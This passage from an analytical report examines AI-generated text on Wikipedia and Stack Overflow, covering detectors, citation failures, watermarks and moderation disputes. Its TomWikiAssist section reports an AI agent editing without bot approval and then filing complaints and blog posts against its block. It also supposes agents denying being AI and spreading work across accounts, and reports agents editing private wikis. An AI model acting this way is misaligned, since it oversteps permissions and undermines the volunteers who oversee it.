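| Influence on article text in some subject categories | Up to January 2025 | About 1% |

The first row comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), for which Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran about 3,000 new pages through two detectors. Some flagged pages covered harmless subjects, while others promoted businesses or political interests. The next two rows are one detector's estimates. They include drafts, many of which never become articles, so part of the rise since 2024 may come from counting different pages. The last row, an estimate by Huang and colleagues, is much lower because most of Wikipedia's text is older than ChatGPT.

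The ban can explain little of the fall from 20 percent to 15 or 16 percent, because editors adopted it on March 20, when the decline had already appeared in early 2026. Other measures came earlier, including fast deletion in August 2025, the November guideline, and an automatic filter for possible AI text on December 5.

The detector may also have missed more AI text in 2026, as models changed and more people used software that disguises AI writing. Suppose 25 percent of new pages contained AI text in both periods. A detector that caught 80 percent of those pages in 2025 would report 20 percent. If it caught only 62 percent of them a few months later, it would report 15.5 percent, even though the real share was the same.

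The share of student editors' text flagged as AI-written also began to fall before the ban. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches newcomers to edit, brings in about 19 percent of new active editors on English Wikipedia, many of them university students writing for a course. The flagged share peaked in spring 2025, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), and fell to just above 10 percent after the organization introduced training and automatic warnings that autumn.

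These figures don't isolate the effect of the training either, because there was no comparable group of students without it. Ukrainian Wikipedia could serve as a comparison for the English ban, since it adopted its own ban two months later. Researchers could run the same detector on both editions and see whether the share of AI text fell in each after its ban took effect.

### Real sources that don't support the text

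The best evidence for the ban comes from Wiki Education's audit of its participants' articles. In summer 2025, staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 percent, all created after ChatGPT launched. Staff then compared the flagged articles with their sources.

Wiki Education had expected to find invented references, but only 7 percent of the 178 flagged articles, or about 12, cited sources that didn't exist, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. More than two-thirds, at least 119, failed verification because they cited real and seemingly relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. In most of the 178 articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

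A sentence can fail verification and still be true. Suppose a chatbot writes that a town's paper mill closed in 1931 and cites a real history of the county. The mill may have closed that year, but if the book never mentions the closure, a reader can't tell from the citation.

林 takes an example from the cleanup project's page, the article on the beetle species *Estola albosignata*. AI-written passages in the article cited German and French publications that existed but were off topic. The French one was about a different species. An editor who only confirmed that the publications existed would have found nothing wrong, and one who couldn't read French or German might not have checked further.

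To check a citation properly, a person has to confirm that the source exists, find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Software can easily do the first step, but most of the articles in Wiki Education's audit would probably pass a test for working links, such as the one X gives AI writers.

Chatbots make this mistake even when they have the facts right. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. But he said that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down" (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). On the same panel, the art historian Oliver Wunsch said he had always found at least one claim that failed verification in his students' flagged text. He also noticed that chatbots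 favored free websites over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship.

The audit covered only flagged articles, which is an important gap. People also misread sources and attach citations to the wrong sentences, so some of the other 2,900 articles would have failed. Without checking a sample of them, nobody can say how much worse the AI text was. The reviewers also knew that Pangram had flagged the articles they were reading. Still, human error is unlikely to produce many articles in which almost no citation supports its sentence.

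The articles in the audit also date from 2022 to mid-2025, and models have improved since then. Ross's and Wunsch's comments suggest that the problem persists, but they don't include a new failure rate. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad", according to *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026).

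### Checking takes longer than writing

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. The organization says this was far more time than the participants had probably spent creating them, and that its staff could have researched and written new articles in less time than it takes to verify AI-written ones.

Checking AI-written articles can take far longer than generating them. Suppose each article has 20 cited sentences and a reviewer needs five minutes to find and read the passage behind each one. A full check then takes 100 minutes per article, or about 300 hours for 178 articles, which a chatbot could draft in an afternoon. If two-thirds of the articles fail, a reviewer must check an average of three to find a usable one, which takes five hours.

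Rejecting a very bad article is much quicker. If 90 percent of its citations fail, a reviewer who checks two at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Better models could make errors harder to find, although an article with fewer errors does less harm. If only one of the 20 sentences is wrong, the reviewer has to check about ten on average to find it. If none are wrong, the reviewer has to check all 20 before approving the article.

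When volunteers find a failure, the cleanup project's guide advises them to trace who added the text, look at that person's other recent additions and ask about AI use before assuming bad faith. They can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard. Wiki Education's staff moved newer articles back to private drafts and cut others down to a few supportable sentences. They proposed some articles for deletion, but other editors canceled several of those proposals.

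Fast deletion doesn't help much with this kind of article because it requires obvious signs of AI writing, such as invented references, and only about 12 of the 178 articles had such signs. A page with real but irrelevant citations and no leftover chatbot phrases will usually need a slower review. Unlike an unrated Community Note, the page stays visible during that review.

The ban shifts some of the work of checking to the person who wants to add the text. A volunteer who has good evidence that a chatbot wrote a passage can remove it without first checking every citation. Without the ban, the contributor could insist that someone identify each error.

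Wiki Education uses a gentler version of the same idea. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage behind every claim. If the participant can do this, the text may return. This protects people whose own writing resembles a chatbot's, and it makes the person who added the text do the first round of checking. It works partly because Wiki Education can contact its students through their courses, whereas an anonymous contributor who has added ten articles can stop replying.

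Stopping people before they publish saves more work. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked its participants' edits almost immediately and emailed them whenever the AI detector Pangram flagged one. Of 1,406 alerts, only 314 concerned live articles, and most of the others came from early exercises and drafts. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about a quarter of participants to add AI text to articles, but only 5 percent received an alert for doing so. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported that autumn, 217 had more than one alert of any kind.

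Wikipedia itself has added a similar warning. Since September 24, 2026, the visual editor on English Wikipedia has checked for hidden data that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini attach to copied text. When someone pastes a long enough passage with this data, the editor prompts them to keep or remove it, and anyone who keeps it has to give a reason. The warning may stop beginners who don't know the rule, but it can't detect AI-written text once the hidden data is gone.

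### Good prose is no longer evidence of care

Experienced editors can't check every citation, so they have always relied on clues. A newcomer who wrote clearly and seemed to know the subject probably deserved some trust. Ross argues that AI has undermined this judgment because anyone can use it to produce plausible, coherent prose.

Suppose half of all newcomers are careful and half are careless, and 80 percent of the careful ones write fluent, encyclopedic prose but only 20 percent of the careless ones do. An editor who sees such prose can be 80 percent confident that its author is careful. If chatbots help 80 percent of the careless newcomers write equally well, that confidence falls to 50 percent, and the editor can no longer use fluent writing to judge how carefully a newcomer works.

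The same change helps people who want to manipulate articles. Promotional writing used to be easy to spot, because imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone took effort. According to Ross, AI removes that obstacle and lets one person work on many more articles. Obscure articles have become targets too, since chatbots quickly pick up new edits and repeat them to users.

Editors have responded by collecting signs of AI writing, such as curly quotation marks, overuse of "moreover" and descriptions of places as "breathtaking". These signs help volunteers decide where to look first, but they can cast suspicion on honest writers. In the forum discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia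 Foundation, which runs the site, and says neither helped. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, and nobody appears to have counted how often such accusations are wrong.

### Help that leaves the writing to people

Wikipedia has used automation for most of its history. In 2002, a program called rambot started most of the site's articles on American towns, cities and counties by turning US census data into short articles. Since 2010, ClueBot NG has used machine learning to catch vandalism. Bots need approval and a human supervisor. Rambot's articles could be dull, but each figure came from a known entry in the census data. When a language model writes freely, its sentences have no such fixed connection to its sources.

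AI can help with research without breaking that connection, because a person still reads the source and writes the sentence. In fall 2025, Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia work. Of 102 responses, 87 percent called it helpful. Students used it to find missing topics and sources, correct grammar and compare their drafts with the assignment's requirements. The survey was informal, and a student may find a suggestion helpful without knowing that it is wrong. But if the student looks at each suggested source, a poor suggestion wastes only the time spent looking.

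Finding errors may be the most valuable use of AI on Wikipedia. Wales has suggested AI could spot inconsistencies and missing information in articles. He also thinks AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). One volunteer has already built an AI tool that looks for citations that don't support the text, though Lebleu warns that it makes mistakes too.

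A tool like this could reduce the imbalance between writing and checking. If it correctly picked out the two most doubtful citations among 20, a reviewer could begin with ten minutes of reading instead of 100. A false alarm would waste five minutes, but a missed error could stay in the article if the reviewer trusted the tool and read nothing else. Kim and colleagues found that language models tend to accept one another's mistakes, which is a reason for caution, although a model that reads the cited page has more information than one that relies on memory.

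The case for AI translation is strongest in small-language editions. An edition with few volunteers may have no article on a common disease, while the English article is long and well sourced. One bilingual volunteer with a language model could translate several articles in the time it takes to write one. But with so few volunteers, fewer people will notice if the model changes a dose or adds a sentence. Detectors are also less useful in these editions. In a test described in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of AI text in languages other than English.

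Even a perfect translation may repeat an unsupported claim, because the translator can copy a footnote without reading the source. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, raises the question of how far content can move from its original source and still count as verifiable. It urges developers to focus on verifiability, which it regards as one of the main differences between writing for Wikipedia and other text generation. For a small Wikipedia edition, a short translation whose sources someone has opened may be more useful than a complete one that nobody can check.

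Some long-time contributors, including Knipel and the Wikipedia historian Andrew Lih in 2023, have worried that Wikipedia will become too resistant to new tools. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation halted a test of AI-generated article summaries after editors called it a "ghastly idea", even though the summaries would not have replaced any article text. The March rule, however, still lets editors use AI for research, error-finding and supervised translation.

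### TomWikiAssist

An AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, shortly before editors adopted the ban. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The agent researched and wrote articles on its own, including ones about Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, two approaches to making AI safer.

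A volunteer known as SecretSpectre noticed the account after it had published several articles and asked about it. The agent immediately confirmed that it was an AI. Lebleu then blocked it for breaking the rule against unregistered bots, as ForkLog reports. The agent later filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, and published blog posts criticizing the block. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent as writing that its edits "cited verifiable sources".

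The block came before the ban on AI text and rested on the older bot rule, although the case has become associated with the ban. The bot rule applied regardless of the articles' quality. Jacobs could have applied for approval, and reviewers could have examined a few test edits before the agent wrote more. The guideline in place since March 20 would prohibit the agent's articles even if every citation were correct, because they fit neither exception, as Gizmodo points out.

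This is the most debatable part of the ban. If the agent's citations supported its text, Wikipedia lost some usable articles. But someone would have had to read all the sources to find out, and the agent could have produced new articles faster than volunteers could check them. Wikipedia could have required Jacobs to verify each claim before publication, as Wiki Education requires of its students, but editors would then have had to trust his checks or repeat them.

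Editors discussed at length how to handle the account, although the case was unusually easy. The username hinted at automation, and the agent admitted it was an AI when asked. An operator who wanted to avoid a block could choose an ordinary name, have the agent deny being an AI and spread its articles over several accounts. Volunteers would then have to infer from the text and the editing pattern that software had written the articles.

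## Detecting AI-written contributions

When contributors don't disclose that they used AI, Wikipedia's volunteers have three kinds of evidence. A detector can estimate whether AI wrote the text, and readers can check it against a list of stylistic signs common in chatbot writing. An account's behavior can also be suspicious, such as posting several long articles within minutes. None of this proves who wrote a text, and a short note provides much less material for the first two methods than an article does.

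### Scores, phrases and behavior

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. Trained detectors learn the difference from large collections of human and AI text. Zero-shot detectors don't need this training. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to pick words they rate as likely. Others have a model correct the grammar and measure how much the text changes, because people usually make more mistakes than models do.

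The stylistic signs of AI writing have changed since WikiProject AI Cleanup began. In 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT's text was easy to spot because it repeated stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" and often ended with a conclusion, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of Lebleu's *IEEE Spectrum* interview. Volunteers collected such phrases in Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/AI catchphrases*. By 2025, the signs were more structural, such as frequent lists of three and contrasts that begin by denying something. "The bridge is not just a crossing but a symbol of resilience, unity and progress" has both. A page full of such sentences is suspicious, though a single one means little. Volunteers can search for a stock phrase, but they usually have to read the page to notice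 these patterns.

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing is advice rather than policy, and it warns that people also write this way, since the models learned from human text that included Wikipedia. The guide also asks editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, as quoted in beSpacific's *Signs of AI writing*. Removing an article's clichés but leaving its unsupported claims only makes the article harder to identify as AI-written.

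An account's behavior is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on writing style. Lebleu gives the example of an account that produces five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes. Nobody types that fast, although a person could have written the articles offline and posted them together. Someone posting AI-written articles can also avoid suspicion by posting more slowly.

### Tests on real editing tasks

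Researchers have often tested detectors on whole articles that a model wrote from a one-line prompt. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests them on text from tasks closer to those Wikipedia editors say they might use AI for. Models wrote the first paragraph of a section using retrieved sources, continued a paragraph that a person had started, summarized an article, or rewrote a biased passage in a neutral tone. The benchmark has 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and its six models include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

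Four ready-made detectors were right more than 93 percent of the time on whole articles by GPT-4o. On the editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47 and 73 percent, and guessing would have scored 50 percent. The researchers then tested seven zero-shot detectors and two that they had trained themselves, for a total of 12 different detectors, since one appeared in both tests. These are the results for English, averaged over the six models:

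| Task | Seven zero-shot detectors, average | Best zero-shot detector | Two trained detectors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an article | 61.6% | 75.8% | 90.9% |
| First paragraph of a section | 59.0% | 75.6% | 86.8% |
| Continuation of a human paragraph | 53.4% | 61.8% | 85.3% |
| Neutral rewrite of a paragraph | 59.3% | 73.8% | 79.7% |
| Neutral rewrite of one sentence | 54.7% | 64.2% | 64.0% |

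The zero-shot detectors did worst on continuations, probably because these texts mix human and AI writing. The trained detectors did worst on single rewritten sentences, which are short and mostly human. When Wikipedia editors make a biased English sentence neutral, they delete on average 14 percent of its words and add 7 percent, and the models learned from such examples to make similarly small changes. Wikipedia's rule permits AI copyedits but prohibits AI rewriting, which is hard to enforce because even trained detectors are unreliable on the small changes that separate the two.

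The trained detectors also had an advantage over a volunteer, because the researchers trained a separate one for each combination of task, language and model, so each had already seen similar text. A detector trained only on English summaries averaged 72.1 percent on the other tasks, and one trained on first paragraphs averaged 60.5 percent. Detectors trained on whole articles never exceeded 73.3 percent on the English editing tasks, partly because they relied on formatting such as heading marks. Detectors trained on editing tasks did much better, and they also worked on whole articles, news stories and reviews.

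The test's smaller predecessor, *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It tested eight detectors on first paragraphs, summaries and neutral rewrites by four models. The trained detectors averaged 78 percent accuracy and the zero-shot ones 58 percent. Neither benchmark tests detectors on AI-translated articles, though *WETBench* calls translation an important and underexplored problem. Both also leave out commercial detectors such as Pangram.

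### Pangram and student work from before ChatGPT

Before adopting Pangram, Wiki Education ran years of past student work through the detector. It found "zero hits from before late 2022 when ChatGPT launched", Ross said on Wiki Education's September 2026 panel. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, was on the same panel, but the test is better evidence than a seller's figures because a customer ran it. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, claims to wrongly flag less than 1 percent of human work. When Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023, including Turnitin's, none reached 80 percent accuracy.

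A detector can still make false flags even if it made none in a test. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts, its chance of flagging none of *n* human texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is above 5 percent when *p* is below about 3/*n*. No flags among 300 human texts is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1 percent, and no flags among 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1 percent. Ross didn't say how many of the texts were older than ChatGPT.

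Tests on old student work also can't measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Old work may be easier to tell apart from AI text than current human writing is. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that people pick up habits from the AI text they read, which narrows the difference between human and AI writing.

### How often a flag is right

A detector's accuracy doesn't tell a volunteer how likely a flagged page is to be AI-written. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all pages that AI wrote:

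**share of flags that are right = AI pages flagged ÷ (AI pages flagged + human pages flagged)**

Suppose 15 percent of new pages are AI-written, close to one estimate for early 2026, and a judge catches 90 percent of them. Out of 1,000 new pages, the judge flags 135 of the 150 that are AI-written. If the judge also flags 10 percent of the 850 human-written pages, that adds 85 false flags, and only 135 of the 220 flags, or 61 percent, are correct. If the judge flags just 1 percent of the human-written pages, that adds 8.5 false flags on average, and 94 percent of all flags are correct.

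| AI-written pages | Flags that are right, 10% false positive rate | Flags that are right, 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 15% | 61% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The share of an expert's AI tags that are wrong depends partly on how many of the pages they check are AI-written. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* overlooks this. It cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly judged whether AI had written an article about 90 percent of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That would be true if half of the pages were AI-written. If 15 percent are, and the expert is equally good at recognizing both kinds of page, about four of the ten tags are wrong. Volunteers don't check pages at random, so the share of AI-written pages among those they examine is probably higher than 15 percent.

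The same calculation shows that the weaker detectors can contribute little. If 15 percent of texts were AI-written, and the trained detectors in *TSM-BENCH* missed AI text at the same rate as they wrongly flagged human text, 54 percent of their flags on first paragraphs would be right, but only 24 percent of their flags on single rewritten sentences.

A second piece of evidence can make a flag much more reliable. If two judges with a 90 percent catch rate and a 10 percent false positive rate both flag a page, and their errors are independent, they are right 93 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for one judge. But stylistic signs are rarely independent. Someone who likes lists of three may also like neat contrasts, and a detector may react to the same features that made the volunteer suspicious. An impossible posting speed, or a citation unrelated to the sentence it supports, is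 more useful as additional evidence because it doesn't come from the writer's style.

### Wrongful accusations

Detectors may wrongly flag some writers more often than others. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2023 experiment in which some detectors were biased against people writing English as a second language, probably because these writers often use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. Geng and Poibeau also cite a 2025 study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to a writer's proficiency. Newer detectors may have improved, but Wiki Education's check doesn't show whether they have, because its published summary gives no separate result for students writing in a second language.

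Even a small bias makes a flag less trustworthy for the people it affects. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of native speakers' pages and 8 percent of other writers' pages. With the same base rate and catch rate as before, a flag is right 94 percent of the time for the first group and 67 percent for the second. On Wikipedia, the second group includes many people with a good reason to use AI to correct their own English or to translate articles from a language they know well, both of which the rule allows.

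A flag can also correctly identify AI text but attribute it to the wrong person. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told Wiki Education's panel that some of her students' flags came from AI text already in the articles they were editing. She said she handles flagged work "very carefully". Volunteers can use a tool called WikiBlame to find out who added a passage, as 林 notes, and this takes much less time than repairing the damage from a false accusation.

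Geng and Poibeau also question whether "AI-written" is a clear category. A person may write a paragraph and have a model polish it, or correct a model's draft so thoroughly that little of it remains. Most detectors label such text as either human or AI. Geng and Poibeau conclude that a detector's result should serve as a reference and never decide a case alone.

### Watermarks and short notes

AI companies can make detection easier by adding a watermark to text as their models write it. At many points in a sentence, a model could use any of several words. A typical watermark uses a secret key to favor some of them slightly, and software with the key can check whether the favored words appear more often than they would by chance.

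The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic says its Claude models released since August 2, 2026 add a watermark worldwide, and that the mark survives copying and some editing (Keverenge, 2026, *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*). OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU in October, but developers who use its API have to opt in. OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). The company calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

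A watermark shows that a model produced some of the words, but Wikipedia needs to know whether the editor used the model in a way its rule permits. Claude's mark can also appear on human writing that Claude has edited, according to Southern's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (2026). An editor who asks Claude to fix the grammar in her own paragraph, which the rule permits, could therefore end up with marked text. Someone who generates a whole article with a model that doesn't watermark its output would leave no mark.

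Watermark detection also needs enough text to be reliable. For one scheme, *Watermarking AI Text with Markov Chains* calculates that the chance of a false positive falls exponentially with length and is below 0.011 percent at 100 words. If the same curve holds for shorter texts, the upper bound is about 1 percent at 50 words and about 10 percent at 25. Those are the two false positive rates in the table above, so cutting a text from 50 words to 25 could make a fairly reliable flag doubtful.

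Detectors that rely on style have the same difficulty, though nobody can calculate it as exactly. A Community Note is usually a few dozen words long, so it may contain no list of three or stock phrase even if AI wrote it. The format also makes human and AI notes more alike, because every writer is supposed to state a correction neutrally and link to a source, which leaves little room for personal style. An article gives a detector many paragraphs to examine, and its author usually has more freedom in arranging them.

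### What labels miss

X avoids the problem for notes that come through its AI Note Writer API by labeling everything an enrolled AI writer submits. The label depends on how the note arrived, so it is as reliable for a ten-word note as for a fifty-word one, and X can't mistake a person who writes like a chatbot for an AI. The labels also let Purnell count AI notes without a detector.

The AI label doesn't cover notes that people get from a chatbot and paste into the ordinary form, so Purnell's data would count those notes as human. In March 2026, labeled AI writers submitted 12.7 percent of notes. If chatbots had written one in ten of the remaining notes, AI's real share would have been about 21 percent.

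Automated accounts outside the interface, such as the one behind Web3 Antivirus's scam warnings, are missing too. They may be easier to detect by their behavior than their prose, because a person would struggle to write tens of thousands of notes in a year. But an operator could avoid standing out this way by spreading the notes across many accounts.

Whether people disclose AI use depends partly on the consequences. X gives developers a better reason to disclose than Wikipedia does, because enrolling gives an AI writer its feeds of posts and its quota. On Wikipedia, disclosed AI text is usually removed unless one of the exceptions applies, so people who want to keep their AI text online have a reason to hide where it came from. TomWikiAssist was blocked soon after it admitted to being an AI.

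An official channel also doesn't stop software that bypasses it. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation complained that AI agents from OpenAI had edited its private wikis and put a heavy load on its servers, according to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*.

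## Question-and-answer sites: Stack Overflow and Cofacts

Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers more than three years before English Wikipedia banned AI-written article text. The ban dealt with the many bad answers, but it couldn't stop the number of questions from falling. The site received more than 100,000 questions in the month ChatGPT came out and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. A programmer can ask a chatbot instead of posting, which leaves nothing for volunteers to answer or other readers to check.

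### The ban of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Stack Overflow banned answers written with it on December 5. The moderators wrote that its "average rate of getting correct answers" was too low, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* also quotes them as saying that users had posted thousands of these answers, and that spotting a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject.

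Moderators could therefore penalize people for posting ChatGPT answers even if the answers were otherwise acceptable. As on Wikipedia, the rule meant volunteers did not have to prove a text wrong before removing it.

### Wrong answers that read well

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested the moderators' claim about accuracy. They selected 517 Stack Overflow questions, some popular and some obscure, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and checked its answer sentence by sentence against the one the asker had accepted. They found that 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one error, whether a single wrong sentence or errors throughout.

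About 98 percent of the code examples were syntactically correct, but many used faulty logic or misused a library's functions. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a loop that could run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10.

The researchers then showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT. When an answer was wrong, the programmers failed to notice 39 percent of the time. They preferred the ChatGPT answer in 35 percent of the pairs, and 77 percent of those answers were wrong. They correctly identified which answer came from ChatGPT 81 percent of the time, so they probably missed many of the errors even though they knew ChatGPT had written the text. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had made them believe a wrong answer.

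These error rates are out of date, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The test with programmers was also small, producing only 56 pairs of ratings. The reasons people gave for missing errors may still apply to newer models, which also write fluent explanations.

Such errors make a vote less reliable because everyone reads the same persuasive explanation. If eleven voters each had a 61 percent chance of recognizing a wrong answer, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would reject it in just over three-quarters of cases. But an explanation that misleads one voter is likely to mislead others, so the real figure would probably be lower.

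### When running the code exposes an error

All 12 programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study tried out code from at least one answer, and some also looked up unfamiliar terms in the documentation.

Readers who test a wrong answer find the error only if they try an input that triggers it. Suppose someone asks how to sort a list of scores, and a fluent answer recommends JavaScript's default sort, which compares numbers as text. One reader tries it on 3, 1 and 2, gets 1, 2 and 3, and votes the answer up. Another tries 10 and 9, and the program leaves them in the wrong order. If one tester in five chooses numbers that expose the mistake, the chance that at least one tester finds it is 89 percent with ten testers and 36 percent with two.

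The person who finds the mistake may be outvoted nine to one, but they can post the two numbers in a comment, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the test in seconds. One reproducible failure can outweigh any number of votes, so this kind of checking needs only one careful reader. A site with fewer users is less likely to have that reader, so losing users matters even if most of them never found an error.

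Many errors don't show up this way. Code can run correctly and still leave a security hole, or work on a hundred records and fail on a million. An answer about why a language behaves as it does may contain no code. Kabir and colleagues found that people often missed errors when checking an answer meant setting up a program or reading long documentation. A voter who doesn't do that work can judge only how the answer is written.

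Some evidence suggests that askers noticed a problem. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) compared Stack Overflow users in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They distinguished users who had mainly asked questions from those who had mainly answered them. They also had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 questions from the site and measured how closely users' answers resembled the model's.

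After the release, the habitual askers' answers became more like GPT-3.5's, while those of the habitual answerers barely changed. The acceptance rate of the askers' answers immediately fell by 2.0 percentage points, while the answerers' rate rose by 2.3 points. The researchers found no sign that harder questions or more competition explained the askers' decline. Errors in AI-assisted answers might explain it, but so might a growing preference for familiar experts. An answer's resemblance to GPT-3.5's also doesn't prove that the writer used it.

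### The moderators' strike

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites run by one company. Volunteers do most of the moderating, and each community elects a few of them to handle difficult cases. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company privately told these moderators on May 29, 2023 to stop flagging AI content, then published a conflicting policy the next day.

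The company also told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors. Some Stack Overflow moderators replied that detectors had played little or no part in their decisions. In an open letter on June 5, the moderators announced a strike. They objected that the company had imposed the policy without proper consultation and that they could no longer remove an answer for being AI-generated "outside of exceedingly narrow circumstances", as DevClass reported. A moderator who suspected that a chatbot had written twenty answers would have had to find something else wrong with each one before removing it, which was work the 2022 ban was meant to avoid.

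The strike also showed how much routine work the volunteers did. A striking moderator told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more before company staff acted or enough users flagged it (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023).

Wu and colleagues studied 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They concluded that AI had set off a conflict with older causes. Many volunteers had lost trust in the company during a 2019 dispute over a moderator, and felt it had since made decisions without them. During the strike, the company's chief executive also pushed to stop publishing the data dump, a free copy of everything people had written on the sites. Contributors who believed in free knowledge saw this as a second betrayal.

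DevClass reported that negotiations ended on August 2, 2023, with an agreement under which the company again allowed moderators to remove some suspected AI content. Some contributors had already started moving to smaller sites such as Codidact and TopAnswers.

Each Stack Exchange community can now set its own rule on AI content. *UQ* (2025), a study that tested language models on unsolved Stack Exchange questions, reports that the network had no general ban in August 2025. The cryptography site allowed AI content if the writer credited the tool, while the mathematics and science fiction sites prohibited it. Stack Overflow's ban page was still online when Kim, Vitale and colleagues consulted it on September 7, 2026. The company itself has been less strict. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes its experiment with an "Answer Assistant" on other sites in the network, intended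 to reduce the number of unanswered questions.

### What bans did on smaller sites

By April 2023, 18 Stack Exchange communities had banned AI-generated content. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 85 similar communities that had no ban. Before the bans, a detector flagged AI content at about the same rate in both groups. Afterward, the rate fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

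After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13 percent, but the share that had an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, a fifth of its usual level of about 17 percent. Both effects came from communities outside science and technology, where questions rose by about 25 percent and the share with a quickly accepted answer fell by 6.7 points. Neither measure changed significantly in the technical communities.

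The drop in accepted answers is a loss for people who wanted a quick reply, but it doesn't show that they got worse answers. An asker can accept a wrong answer that reads well, so a ban that removed such answers would lower this measure while improving the site. The extra questions suggest that people value a place where they can expect a person to reply, at least on subjects where experience matters. These findings may not hold for Stack Overflow, which was getting tens of thousands of questions a week when the busiest community in the comparison received about 525.

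Liu (2026, *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*) looked for traces of AI in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, again without Stack Overflow, by counting 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". From spring 2023 to March 2024, the share of answers containing these words was about 14 percent above its earlier trend. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been as common as these 56, and none rose by more than about 7 percent.

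The rise varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, the AI-typical words rose by about 29 percent compared with ordinary words. On the third with the most editing, they didn't rise at all. The same difference appeared among answers that nobody had edited, which suggests that it didn't come from editors cleaning up AI text. It also depended on how often people had revised their own answers, and hardly at all on how often they had revised other people's.

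People who work to improve their answers may be less likely to paste in a chatbot's, but Liu couldn't test this without a record of who used AI. Liu also had no list of which sites had adopted a ban, so the study doesn't show what the bans achieved.

### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

A public database of Stack Exchange posts shows how far Stack Overflow has declined. These counts come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026):

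| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

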